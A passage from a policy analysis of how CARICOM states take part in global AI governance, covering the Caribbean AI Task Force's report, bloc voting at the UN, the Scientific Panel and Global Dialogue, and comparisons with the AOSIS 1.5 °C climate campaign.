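A sceptic could reply that Caribbean governments find staff and money for whatever they consider important, and that they haven't considered AI important enough. Good evidence supports this. Guyana has had large oil revenues since 2020 and sent its vice president to New Delhi, yet it has no AI strategy. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has not brought its Privacy Act into force in 23 years. CARICOM adopted a declaration on autonomous weapons in 2023, when it had no more AI specialists than it has now.

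The two UN resolutions on AI from 2024 offer a better test, because an ambassador can co-sponsor a resolution in a few minutes with almost no resources. Eight of CARICOM's fourteen UN members co-sponsored at least one, according to the lists in Alexander and colleagues. A shortage of means can't explain why Haiti, the lowest-ranked member in the readiness index, co-sponsored the American resolution while Jamaica, now the highest-ranked, co-sponsored neither.

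Diplomatic ties with Taiwan may also have kept some CARICOM states from co-sponsoring the resolution that China had led, even if their ministers cared a great deal about AI. None of the five that recognised Taiwan in 2024 (Belize, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines) co-sponsored it.

Low priority probably explains the omissions that would take little work to fix, such as an unsigned declaration or a law that never came into force. It explains much less about drafting, which takes months of skilled work that a cabinet can't supply just by deciding that AI matters. Low priority and a shortage of skilled staff also reinforce each other. A minister rarely gives priority to a subject on which nobody has briefed her, and a ministry whose only AI official is abroad for 40 working days a year has nobody to write the briefing while that official is away.

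It may be reasonable for a small state to give international AI talks low priority. After Hurricane Melissa, a Jamaican official who spent a week on housing could help get roofs rebuilt, while a week on a voluntary AI declaration might produce only a minor change in wording. Governments would have more reason to send an official if she could represent several of them, or if the forum had the power to make decisions.

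## Speaking as a bloc

If Antigua and Barbuda's AI official also spoke for the thirteen other CARICOM states in the UN, her 106 working days of meetings and preparation a year would serve all fourteen. The total would be about 250 days if each government also spent ten days agreeing on her instructions, compared with about 1,480 if each sent its own official.

Small states also act as a bloc so that companies take them more seriously. An AI company can ignore a request from Dominica more easily than one from CARICOM, which has sixteen million people. But CARICOM is still a small market. It has fewer people than the Netherlands, and well over half of them live in Haiti, where few can afford an AI subscription. Acting together probably helps more at the UN, where CARICOM's members have fourteen votes.

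Craig Ramlal told the region's first AI forum in July 2026 that national markets were too small, skilled people too thinly spread and costs too high. He said the "minimum viable scale" was regional, according to The UWI (2026). Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that another speaker, Graeme Thomson, denied that cooperation meant surrendering sovereignty and called it "exercising sovereignty intelligently". Thomson's organisation, World Digital Governance, was the forum's main sponsor.

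Each state does lose some freedom when it negotiates as part of a bloc. CARICOM's heads of government normally need unanimity for a binding decision, so any one of them can block it. Its councils of ministers can decide by a three-quarters majority, so twelve of the fifteen members can outvote the other three. Jamaica could then have to defend a position in New York that it had voted against in a council. A shared delegate also has less room to bargain, because she may have to consult fourteen capitals before accepting new wording.

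In 2008, most Caribbean governments signed a trade agreement with the EU that they had negotiated as a group. Guyana's president, Bharrat Jagdeo, thought the deal gave Europe too much and at first refused to sign. Guyana signed within days, because its exports would otherwise have faced European tariffs.

### The Caribbean AI Task Force

The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an organisation of Caribbean governments, set up the Caribbean AI Task Force. The CTU's ministers gave the task force one year to recommend AI policies that Caribbean states could share, and asked it to coordinate the forum.

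Ramlal chaired the group, and Christopher Reckord, who heads Jamaica's national AI task force, was vice chair. The 36 members came from governments, regulators, universities, UN agencies and companies, including IBM. According to Ramlal's (2026) launch slides, *Final Report on AI Harmonization*, they served in a personal capacity, and the public-sector nominees came from seven countries. At least five members worked for Trinidad and Tobago's government or its telecommunications regulator. No one on the final list has a listed affiliation in Haiti.

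The Task Force released an interim report in Port of Spain in December 2025 and gathered comments on it at seminars, panels and conferences. It launched the final report at the forum on 23 and 24 July 2026. The report states that the Caribbean "stands as one voice with an agreed set of values". This claim is premature, because the Task Force's members could not commit their governments, and no cabinet had adopted the text.

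The report describes four gaps. Caribbean states are missing from the groups that write the rules (representation), and each of them deals with large technology companies alone (coordination). Governments announce plans without a budget, a responsible office or a way to check progress (implementation). The region's universities do some AI research, but little of it turns into products (research). The Task Force took the first three gaps from the UN Advisory Body and added the fourth. As evidence of the research gap, the report cites a survey of fifteen Caribbean countries that found 154 technology start-ups and put all fifteen in the earliest stage of development.

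Its seven recommendations are:

1. share data and computing infrastructure
2. adopt a common AI governance framework
3. help existing small businesses use AI before paying for frontier research
4. train people at every level, from basic literacy to specialist research
5. use government purchasing to try out the new standards
6. build AI-assisted disaster warnings for the whole region
7. make CARICOM a coordinated voice in global AI governance

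The common framework would be based on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It would set minimum standards for transparency, sorting AI systems by risk and government purchases of AI, and let each state decide how to apply them. An existing regional body would oversee it. Before using an AI system, public bodies would also have to check how well it works across Caribbean languages and dialects, including Patois.

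Starting from UNESCO's Recommendation saves years of argument, since all fourteen CARICOM states in the UN also belong to UNESCO. Slides from the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, cite the Recommendation's paragraph on including small island states in talks on AI governance, which supports the region's case for a seat. But the Recommendation is very general. It calls for a health ministry to be fair but sets no limit on errors in Kwéyòl, so CARICOM would have to negotiate that limit itself.

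The Task Force advises CARICOM to agree on a single position and form of representation in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It published this advice sixteen days after the Dialogue's first session ended.

The report criticises earlier Caribbean commitments for lacking costs, deadlines and responsible institutions, but its own recommendations have no costs or deadlines and name few institutions. An advisory group can't spend the Caribbean Development Bank's money, so it's reasonable to leave these details to the bodies that must do the work. But according to The UWI, Nigel Cassimire, the CTU's deputy secretary-general, told the forum that it had to produce "time-bound, fundable and measurable" commitments, and the report didn't supply them.

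The report's wording is also cautious on the most important step. One passage states that CARICOM "should develop" a common framework, but another recommends only that the region "evaluate the case" for a CARICOM-wide instrument. A government that wanted to delay could cite the weaker wording.

### Is CARICOM really alone?

The Task Force's table contradicts its claim that only CARICOM lacks a *binding* collective instrument on AI. The table lists ten instruments from other groups and marks only two as binding, both European. The rest are strategies, principles, declarations and other texts without legal force.

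Elsewhere, the report and Ramlal's slides omit the word "binding" and describe CARICOM as the only comparable bloc with no collective instrument. This is closer to the truth, but the table doesn't prove it either, because it leaves out many regional groups, including South Asia's SAARC and West Africa's ECOWAS. It also leaves out CARICOM's 2023 declaration on autonomous weapons, which called for a binding treaty. That declaration covers only one use of AI, but it is a collective text on AI, and the table counts other groups' declarations. CARICOM therefore lacks a *general* AI instrument, which is a smaller failing than the Task Force suggests.

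The region can build on two broader texts. One is UNESCO's Caribbean AI Policy Roadmap, which drew on consultations with more than 1,000 people and organisations. It is advice from a UN agency, though, and no Caribbean government has to follow it.

Governments signed the Santiago Declaration at a ministerial meeting in Chile in October 2023. The Task Force wants a CARICOM instrument to build on the commitments of its six Caribbean signatories, but only four of them are full members of CARICOM: Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Suriname. The other eleven full members never made those commitments. Signing also doesn't seem to have led to much action at home. Of the four, only Jamaica has reported any work on a national AI strategy, while The Bahamas and Trinidad and Tobago are preparing strategies without having signed.

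### What CARICOM has done since

CARICOM's ministers for information and communications technology have "recognised" the Task Force's work as important for shared AI policies, according to Ramlal, but this doesn't oblige anyone to adopt anything. In June 2026, the ministers "reviewed and agreed on frameworks" for AI, cybersecurity and digital skills, according to a CARICOM press release (2026). The release doesn't describe the AI framework or its legal force. The Task Force, whose members included CARICOM's deputy secretary-general, still entered "None" for CARICOM in its final report in July, so the ministers probably had not agreed on a set of common rules.

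At the same meeting, Grenada's prime minister, Dickon Mitchell, urged small states to respond together to the changing global rules on AI. Mitchell leads on science and technology among CARICOM's heads of government, so the bloc already has someone who could take responsibility for a joint position.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that CARICOM had adopted an AI instrument since the report, although officials may be preparing one. In November the bloc's security ministers did endorse an updated plan on cybersecurity and cybercrime (CARICOM, 2026). Unlike the AI recommendations, that plan has a steering committee and a coordinating agency, because the ministers assigned the work to IMPACS, CARICOM's security agency.

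CARICOM also has an established process for drafting model laws together. In August its Legal Affairs Committee approved a model bill on the health of fish and other aquatic animals, along with model food-safety regulations, and CARICOM then passed both to officials, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Caricom releases model laws to strengthen aquatic food safety* (2026). A model bill on government purchases of AI could follow the same process. Dominica would then not have to draft its own from scratch, and its parliament could still change the text.

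But the region has already tried this with data protection. Between 2008 and 2013, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) worked with CARICOM and the CTU on model texts for fifteen Caribbean countries, with EU funding. Most CARICOM members still have no working data protection regulator. Shared drafting didn't provide governments with a regulator or a reason to set one up quickly.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is working on the shortage of trained staff. UNDP (2025) says CARICOM's secretariat backed the agency's plans to train public servants across the region to use AI. In November 2025, the two organisations held a workshop for the secretariat's executives (Bahamas Trade Info, *Unlocking AI Potential*, 2025). A joint regional AI programme is to run from 2026 to 2030, and the Task Force says its interim report helped shape the programme. Such training may improve delegates'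 briefings, but governments still have to decide what delegates should ask for.

Caribbean governments could also share costs through the University of the West Indies, which several of them already fund. The university is setting up an AI hub for financial services with the insurer Sagicor and about $5 million in initial funding, according to Nation News (2026). A single island would struggle to pay for such a centre. But because the partner is a financial company, research there will presumably cover banking before other local needs, such as handling emergency calls in Patois.

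### Six layers of interoperability

States can also cooperate without adopting identical laws. ITU's *AI for Good Impact Report* defines interoperability as the ability of AI governance frameworks to work together despite legal, cultural and technical differences. A July 2026 UN white paper divides interoperability into six layers, which the Caribbean AI Task Force applies to the region.

Suppose a Jamaican company builds software that transcribes emergency calls in Caribbean languages and wants to sell it in Barbados and Saint Lucia.

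| Layer | What the three countries would need |
|---|---|
| Semantic | A shared understanding of whether software for emergency calls is "high-risk AI" |
| Ethical | Compatible values, such as UNESCO's principle that people stay responsible for decisions |
| Legal | Laws that let the company sell an approved product in all three countries and process callers' recordings across borders |
| Organisational | Similar purchasing and audit procedures, so that the company doesn't have to start again in each ministry |
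| Technical | Open data formats, so that Saint Lucia can change supplier without losing its records |
| Institutional | A regional body that tests the software once for all three |

The legal layer would probably cause the most trouble. Jamaica's Data Protection Act restricts transfers to countries without adequate protection, and Saint Lucia's law is older and follows a different model. Five Eastern Caribbean states, including Saint Lucia, have shared a telecommunications authority since 2000, which is a good precedent for the institutional layer.

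The Task Force's version of interoperability is stricter than the general idea because it calls for the same definitions and "unified" ethical values across CARICOM. That is closer to harmonisation, meaning common rules. Under ordinary interoperability, Barbados and Jamaica could keep different definitions of high-risk AI as long as each could tell how the other would classify a product. This takes less negotiation, but companies and officials have to keep track of fifteen sets of rules.

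Costa Rica has pushed for a modest start at the global level. Its minister Paula Bogantes Zamora co-chaired a session on interoperability at the Global Dialogue in July. "The world does not need more AI principles," she said, according to a United Nations transcript, and asked for a common way to prove that governments and companies are carrying out the existing ones. The steps she wanted before 2027 included shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reporting. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as "minimum viable interoperability", which coalitions of states would build. CARICOM could join such a coalition before each of its fifteen member states has passed an AI law.

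### What the African and Southeast Asian texts achieved

The African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy gives 55 states a common agenda and lists concerns such as the loss of African knowledge as AI risks. The African Union also has a seat in the G20, and its commission signed the Paris summit's statement alongside individual countries. CARICOM's secretariat has no G20 seat and didn't sign the statement. But the African Union's seat came before the strategy and reflects the size of a continent of some 1.5 billion people, so a Caribbean strategy wouldn't get CARICOM a seat too.

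Africa's experience also shows how long binding rules can take. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014. It needed only fifteen ratifications to take effect, but didn't get the fifteenth until 2023. An AI treaty that took nine years to enter into force would probably have been written for products no longer in use.

ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI the following year. During the drafting, EU officials lobbied Asian governments to follow Europe's stricter approach, but ASEAN kept the guide voluntary. Members remain free to adopt stricter rules of their own, and Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025. Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary guidance and testing tools.

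ASEAN members kept their own position under pressure, and Caribbean states might want to do the same. However, ASEAN has close to 700 million people, and Singapore could supply much of the expertise. It is also hard to find a clause in any global AI agreement that exists because of the ASEAN guide or the African strategy. Both texts are good evidence that a varied region can agree on principles, but weak evidence that this gives it influence over others.

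### Why the 1.5 °C campaign worked

Small islands have changed a global agreement at least once. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), founded in 1990, has 39 members, including all fourteen CARICOM states in the UN. At the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, many governments wanted to limit global warming to 2 °C, while AOSIS asked for 1.5 °C. AOSIS lost, but the final text included a commitment to reconsider the lower figure by 2015. A UN review from 2013 to 2015, which drew on evidence from scientists, concluded that 2 °C could not be considered safe.

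Caribbean activists campaigned before the 2015 Paris climate conference under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". At the conference, Saint Lucia's minister James Fletcher helped run the talks on the temperature goal, and the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands built a coalition that grew to include the EU and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C.

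Several conditions made this possible, and AI meets only some of them.

AOSIS campaigned on one number, which fitted on a banner and anyone could check against a draft agreement. Caribbean governments want AI rules to provide for needs including tests in Creole, help for displaced workers, control of data and access to restricted models. None of these can be expressed as a single number. The closest equivalent is a demand such as "no public use without a test in the local language".

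Rising seas also gave the islands a common interest in survival, but AI affects them much less evenly. Jamaica fears losing outsourcing jobs, The Bahamas wants to attract and control digital infrastructure, and Trinidad and Tobago wants AI tools in its schools.

The islands could cite decades of work by the UN's climate panel. The UN Scientific Panel on AI began work only in 2026. Its first report found that most of the evidence on AI's social and economic effects came from rich, English-speaking settings. The AI panel may become as useful as the climate panel, but it can't yet estimate how much harm AI will do in the Caribbean.

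The climate talks work by consensus and include nearly every state, so a bloc of 39 could make it very difficult to reach an agreement that left out the 1.5 °C limit. There is no comparable negotiation on a binding AI treaty. AOSIS also had a strong moral claim, since its members produced less than 1 percent of global emissions and faced some of the worst damage. Caribbean states have likewise built almost none of the frontier models, but they have much less evidence of harm, and their citizens use the products eagerly.

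AI does meet two of the conditions. Outside experts helped AOSIS with science and law, and UNESCO, the UNDP and the ITU already offer similar help on AI. Large powers also want small states' support at the UN, which a united bloc can use to bargain.

The islands got the 1.5 °C goal into the Paris Agreement, but they couldn't make large emitters meet it. In 2024 the calendar-year average global temperature exceeded the pre-industrial level by more than 1.5 °C for the first time. (The Paris goal concerns longer averages, so governments had not formally missed it.) In November 2026 CARICOM was still asking governments to protect the goal at the next UN climate conference, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *CARICOM issues ministerial declaration ahead of COP* (2026). A treaty clause on AI testing might also go unmet if only the US and Chinese governments can enforce it against the companies.

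### Different interests and powerful friends

Some researchers doubt that developing countries can act as one bloc on AI at all. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a July report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort these countries by what they are able to do and what they want from AI governance. This produces four types:

- **Development-first:** most African Union members, which want AI to serve economic development
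- **Rule-balancing:** ASEAN, which adapts outside rules on safety and compliance
- **Sovereignty-shaping:** India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want their own technology and rules
- **External-embedding:** Caribbean and Pacific island states, which work mainly through regional and international bodies

In the near term, Cai and Guan expect loose coalitions on particular issues rather than a united "third pole" beside the United States and China. Such issues include cheaper computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI in public services. They also argue that inclusion depends less on seats than on the ability to evaluate models, supervise purchases and build datasets.

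The label fits the Task Force well, since it wants to build Caribbean rules on a UNESCO text. But the label is too broad to predict how a Caribbean state will behave. It groups oil-rich Guyana with Haiti, although the two differ in nearly every capability the researchers list. Capability also can't explain why Haiti co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI in 2024 and Jamaica did not, though the researchers treat it as the main explanation for countries' choices.

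The report, by staff at a Chinese university, was presented at China's main AI conference and recommends a new international summit on AI capability and development. Brookings notes that China wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance. The claim that poorer countries need capability more than seats suits a government that can offer them models and data centres. The claim may still be right, and the evidence on Caribbean staffing supports it.

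Great powers have good reason to court small states, because each has a UN vote and even a small project can make a visible difference. The Chinese and French ambassadors attended the opening of the Caribbean AI forum, and Trinidad and Tobago has an education arrangement with OpenAI. None of this is improper, but a minister who has just accepted free software or a data centre may hesitate to back a CARICOM position that the supplier's government dislikes.

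CARICOM has already split under this kind of pressure. In October 2025, when American forces were operating near Venezuela, its leaders called for the Caribbean to remain a zone of peace. Trinidad and Tobago withheld its support and backed the American deployment. A common AI policy would be hard to build without Trinidad and Tobago, which hosts the CTU and whose AI minister, Dominic Smith, is the CTU's president. Relations with China also divide the bloc, because several members recognise Taiwan and would probably stay out of a Chinese-led AI organisation.

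Competition between Washington and Beijing can also help the region. If each wants support for a resolution, fourteen votes cast as a bloc give the region more leverage than fourteen traded separately. The bloc could ask for a language-testing clause in return. This would work only if members turned down private offers, and the state with the best offer would give up the most.

The issue-based coalitions that Cai and Guan expect would avoid some of these problems, because members need to agree on only one subject. Testing AI in Creole languages would be a good subject. Haiti, Jamaica and Saint Lucia share an interest in better tests with Mauritius and Seychelles in the Indian Ocean, and with Vanuatu and Papua New Guinea in the Pacific, where millions of people also speak Creoles. Their governments could pay for shared testing methods and ask AI companies to publish results for each language,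 even if they disagree about Taiwan or Venezuela.

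## Forums open to every state, and how much they decide

CARICOM's fourteen votes matter most in forums that every state can join. The UN now has two such forums for AI, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, and India opened its 2026 summit to many more governments than earlier hosts had. None of the three can make binding rules, but they bring people, subjects and evidence to the attention of powerful governments. Small states have also done a surprising share of the drafting at the UN.

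### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's forty members review existing research and publish one summary report a year. The report must be "non-prescriptive", so members can describe dangers in it but can't tell governments which laws to pass. Military AI is outside the Panel's remit.

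More than 2,600 people applied, from over 140 countries according to iAfrica. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended forty people. The resolution allows no more than two members of any nationality. It also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he helps to lead both of the main international reviews of AI.

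The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one person from the Caribbean, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis. She is an associate professor of computer science at Washington University in St. Louis, Missouri, and studies data visualisation and how people use computers. Two other members come from small island developing states, Leslie Teo of Singapore and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde. Together the three hold 7.5 percent of the panel's forty seats. Small island developing states make up about a fifth of the UN's member states and less than 1 percent of the world's people, so they are under-represented by number of states but over-represented by population.

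### The charge of token inclusion

Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* argues that inclusion on the Panel is token, because organisers can point to members from developing countries while those countries gain no influence. Its author worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where officials from developing countries held senior posts although their home countries had few nuclear scientists. The essay argues that the Panel repeats this pattern. Talented people leave poor countries, study in North America or Europe and stay there, and the UN then counts them as representing countries whose own institutions are no stronger.

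Some of the essay's figures are wrong. It says the members come from 40 countries, but the number is 37 because China, Germany and the United States have two members each. It also says more than two-thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. Only 19 members have a Northern nationality on the UN's list, even counting Russia, Japan, South Korea and Israel as Northern. For the claim to be true, at least eight others would need a second nationality in the Global North, and the list doesn't mention second nationalities.

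The essay's claim about where people work is better supported. Seven of the 21 members from other countries hold posts at universities in North America or Europe, including Ottley and four of the eight Africans. A fifth African member runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce each employ a member.

One reply is that people who emigrate don't forget where they grew up, and that a country of 50,000 people can hardly employ specialists in every field. Some Panel members also built institutions at home. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda. According to IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel*, three members were already partners in a research programme that this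 Canadian development agency runs with the British government. Funding for research in poorer countries can therefore come before a seat on the Panel.

The charge would fit a government or company that cited Ottley's appointment as proof that the Caribbean had been consulted, since she doesn't have to ask the governments of Saint Kitts and Nevis or Jamaica for their views. It doesn't really fit Ottley herself, who can draft and object like any other member.

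### The 72 states that did not vote

The Assembly often approves appointments without a vote, as it did on 12 February 2026 for two members of a UN inspection body. At the same meeting, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel. The result was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote.

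The essay in Envoy interprets these absences as quiet dissatisfaction and says small island states were disproportionately absent, but names none. The UN's published summary names only the four states that opposed the list or abstained, so it doesn't show how many CARICOM states took part. If they had missed the vote at the same rate as everyone else, about five of the fourteen would have been absent.

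States are often absent from Assembly votes. The table compares the Panel vote with five others, using figures from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations General Assembly*, the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026).

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | No recorded vote |
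|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation in Afghanistan, 2025 | 116 | 2 | 12 | 63 |
| Cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, August 2025 | 114 | 1 | 19 | 59 |
| **Scientific Panel on AI, February 2026** | **117** | **2** | **2** | **72** |
| International Wellness Day, March 2026 | 143 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
| International Coffee Day, March 2026 | 150 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Slavery as the gravest crime against humanity, March 2026 | 123 | 3 | 52 | 15 |

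Dissatisfaction with the Panel probably doesn't explain most of the absences. Governments that don't want to vote yes or no can abstain openly, as 52 did on the slavery resolution. All fourteen CARICOM states in the UN belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, which supported the list of experts and regretted that anyone had called a vote (Group of 77, 2026).

Small missions are a better explanation, but an incomplete one. The meeting lasted 41 minutes, according to the United Nations' *Assemblée générale* (2026), and a mission with three diplomats that expected a routine appointment had little reason to send one. Yet 31 more states voted on International Coffee Day four weeks later, which suggests that many small missions can spare someone for a minor item. Almost every state voted on slavery, which matters greatly to Caribbean governments. Short notice and low priority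 together probably account for more of the 72 than size alone.

Unpaid dues explain a few cases. A state loses its vote in the Assembly if it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two full years. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Ghana and Togo had recently paid enough to get below that limit, and the Assembly took note of their payments at the same meeting. Usually only a few states are over the limit at any one time.

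Some governments may also have stayed away to avoid choosing between the Group of 77 and Washington, which would be sensible for a small country that depends on American trade and visas. But the totals don't show whether a diplomat was absent on purpose or was busy elsewhere.

### The American objection

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), the United States also objected to a selection process it considered opaque and to the influence of authoritarian governments, and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

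The complaint about selection has some merit. The UN had to publish its criteria, but Guterres announced his forty names only eight days before the vote, and governments could accept or reject the list only as a whole. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, a manager at Russia's state-owned Sberbank, and could register that objection only by abstaining on the entire list. Britain asked the members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The worry about authoritarian governments is reasonable too. Members serve in a personal capacity, but an expert who lives in Moscow or Beijing takes a greater risk by contradicting the government than one who lives in Paris.

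The Panel can't prescribe anything and the Dialogue adopts no rules, so "dictate" is much too strong a word for what the two bodies do now. Governments created both by consensus, without the United States forcing a vote. Two of the Panel's forty experts are American.

The objection is more convincing as a prediction. The Assembly will review both bodies in the session that opens in September 2027. Oweke points out that governments could then add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or begin work on an international legal instrument. They could also decide that the bodies have failed and close them. An American official who doesn't want a UN treaty on AI has a good reason to object before talks on one start.

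### Two days in Geneva

The United Nations promises on its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website that "every country has a seat at the table of AI". More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states came to the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!. Dividing two six-hour days equally among 170 states would give each about four minutes to speak and leave no time for companies, scientists or campaigners.

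The main product was an 18-page summary, published on 8 September. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wrote it without negotiation between governments, so it isn't binding. The co-chairs found that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Protecting children from AI was one of the themes that came up most, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

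In Geneva, the EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law, while legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China. The division was therefore not simply between the West and everyone else. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so a country can evidently take a fuller position in its own name than it does as a member of a bloc. The scholars thought states were most likely to agree on access to the technology and the ability to govern it.

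Caribbean ministers also link access to ability. In September, the Bahamian innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, asked for small island states to take part in global AI projects from the start. He warned that access would mean little without the capacity to use and maintain the technology, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, asked for small islands to have a meaningful role in shaping AI (ZIZ's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026)).

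### A Caribbean co-chair in New York

Hanley's country, Saint Kitts and Nevis, soon got such a role. On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed its UN ambassador, Mutryce Agatha Williams, as co-chair of the second Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The other co-chair is South Korea's ambassador, Jihoon Cha. The meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

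Williams and Cha will have more to do than López and Tammsaar did. Both pairs choose the main topics and write the summary, but Williams and Cha must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The result feeds into the 2027 review that may decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) expects the search for common understandings to shape the whole process, from the choice of themes to the way the co-chairs run the consultations.

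This is probably the most influential drafting role that a CARICOM government has held in global AI governance, and it is held by the bloc's smallest independent member. Williams can't use it to push Caribbean demands, because other governments would stop trusting her text. But she and Cha have power through their choice of topics. They could, for example, schedule an hour on testing AI in languages with little written text, and other CARICOM delegates could bring a joint proposal to that session.

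Small states have led much of this process. Costa Rica and Spain guided the talks on the founding resolution, and El Salvador and Estonia, which has fewer people than Trinidad and Tobago, ran the first Dialogue. The rule that pairs a developed country with a developing one helps small states take these roles. Rivalry among the large powers probably helps too, since neither the United States nor China would readily let the other write the summary.

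### New Delhi, Bridgetown and Switzerland

India's summit drew in three CARICOM governments that had signed none of the earlier declarations. India also replaced Bletchley's single focus with seven subjects: skills, inclusion, trustworthy AI, science, resilience, access to AI resources and economic growth.

The declaration gave more space to spreading the benefits of AI, which poorer countries wanted, but it left out the Paris statement's references to a UN dialogue and market concentration. During the talks in India, the United States opposed binding international governance of AI, as Envoy notes. The final text covered the subjects India wanted and drew many endorsers, but it was not binding, in line with the US position.

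Guterres chose Barbados for a special summit on AI safety on 23 November, which he was to co-host. The summit was meant to close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a republished UN News report. In September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to the same report.

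That same day, Guterres called for the world to agree on AI oversight within a year (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to secure the agreement. The deadline would fall about two months after the start of the Assembly session that reviews the Panel and the Dialogue.

Switzerland will host the 2027 summit. If it focuses on safety again and uses a guest list similar to Bletchley's, most of the governments that joined in New Delhi will be absent from the discussion of frontier AI.

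### Proposals for fuller participation, and who pays

Critics of the present forums want money and guaranteed places as well as invitations. Few of their proposals have a budget.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to UN meetings | The General Assembly's resolution | Voluntary donations only |
| Research grants | Research agencies and universities | Some, including the Canadian and British programme |
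| Reserved seats for small regions | Ramlal | Needs little money, but the UN bodies on AI have no such seats for islands |
| Translation into more languages | Communities outside the UN's six official languages | None in the resolution |
| A Global Fund on AI | Guterres, the South Centre | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Public computing power | Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | A demand without a budget |

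The resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to pay for delegates' travel and requires them to make their donations public, so others can see who paid for whom. UN staff must support both bodies "within existing resources". But paying for travel doesn't relieve small states' shortage of staff. The Alliance of Small Island States has a better model in its climate work. Donors pay for young officials from the islands to spend a year at their countries' missions in New York, where they learn to negotiate. A similar scheme for AI would train officials whom Williams's neighbours could send to her consultations.

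Reserved seats also have a precedent. The bureau that helps run the UN climate conferences has two members from each of the UN's five regional groups and one from the small islands. A similar rule for the Scientific Panel would have made little difference, since three of its forty members come from small islands anyway. It would have mattered more if it had required one of them to work in the Caribbean, the Pacific or the Indian Ocean.

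Translation would help CARICOM's diplomats very little, because nearly all of them can work in English or French. It would help a Haitian teacher who wanted to read the Panel's findings, and the reports are short enough to translate into Haitian Creole cheaply.

The Global Fund is the largest of the proposals, with a target of US$3 billion that Guterres set in New Delhi. An equal split among the 118 countries that were party to none of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives would give each about US$25 million. Dominica could use its share to run several shared servers and train a generation of engineers, while Nigeria's share would be about 11 US cents per person. The fund would therefore need a rule for dividing the money, and small states would have to decide whether to argue for equal shares or shares based on need.

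The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) included the fund among seven demands. It also called for national control of training data, more partnerships to build skills, compulsory sharing of technology, support for open-source AI, and rules that work together without being identical. Its last demand was for developing countries to take part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. This demand is the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. It is also one of the easiest to meet, because the network of safety institutes could invite more countries to its joint tests without waiting for a treaty.

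Campaign groups went further. In a Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they called on the Dialogue to commit to five things:

- an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from poorer countries for the benefit of foreign companies
- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate law under which all states have duties but richer ones have more
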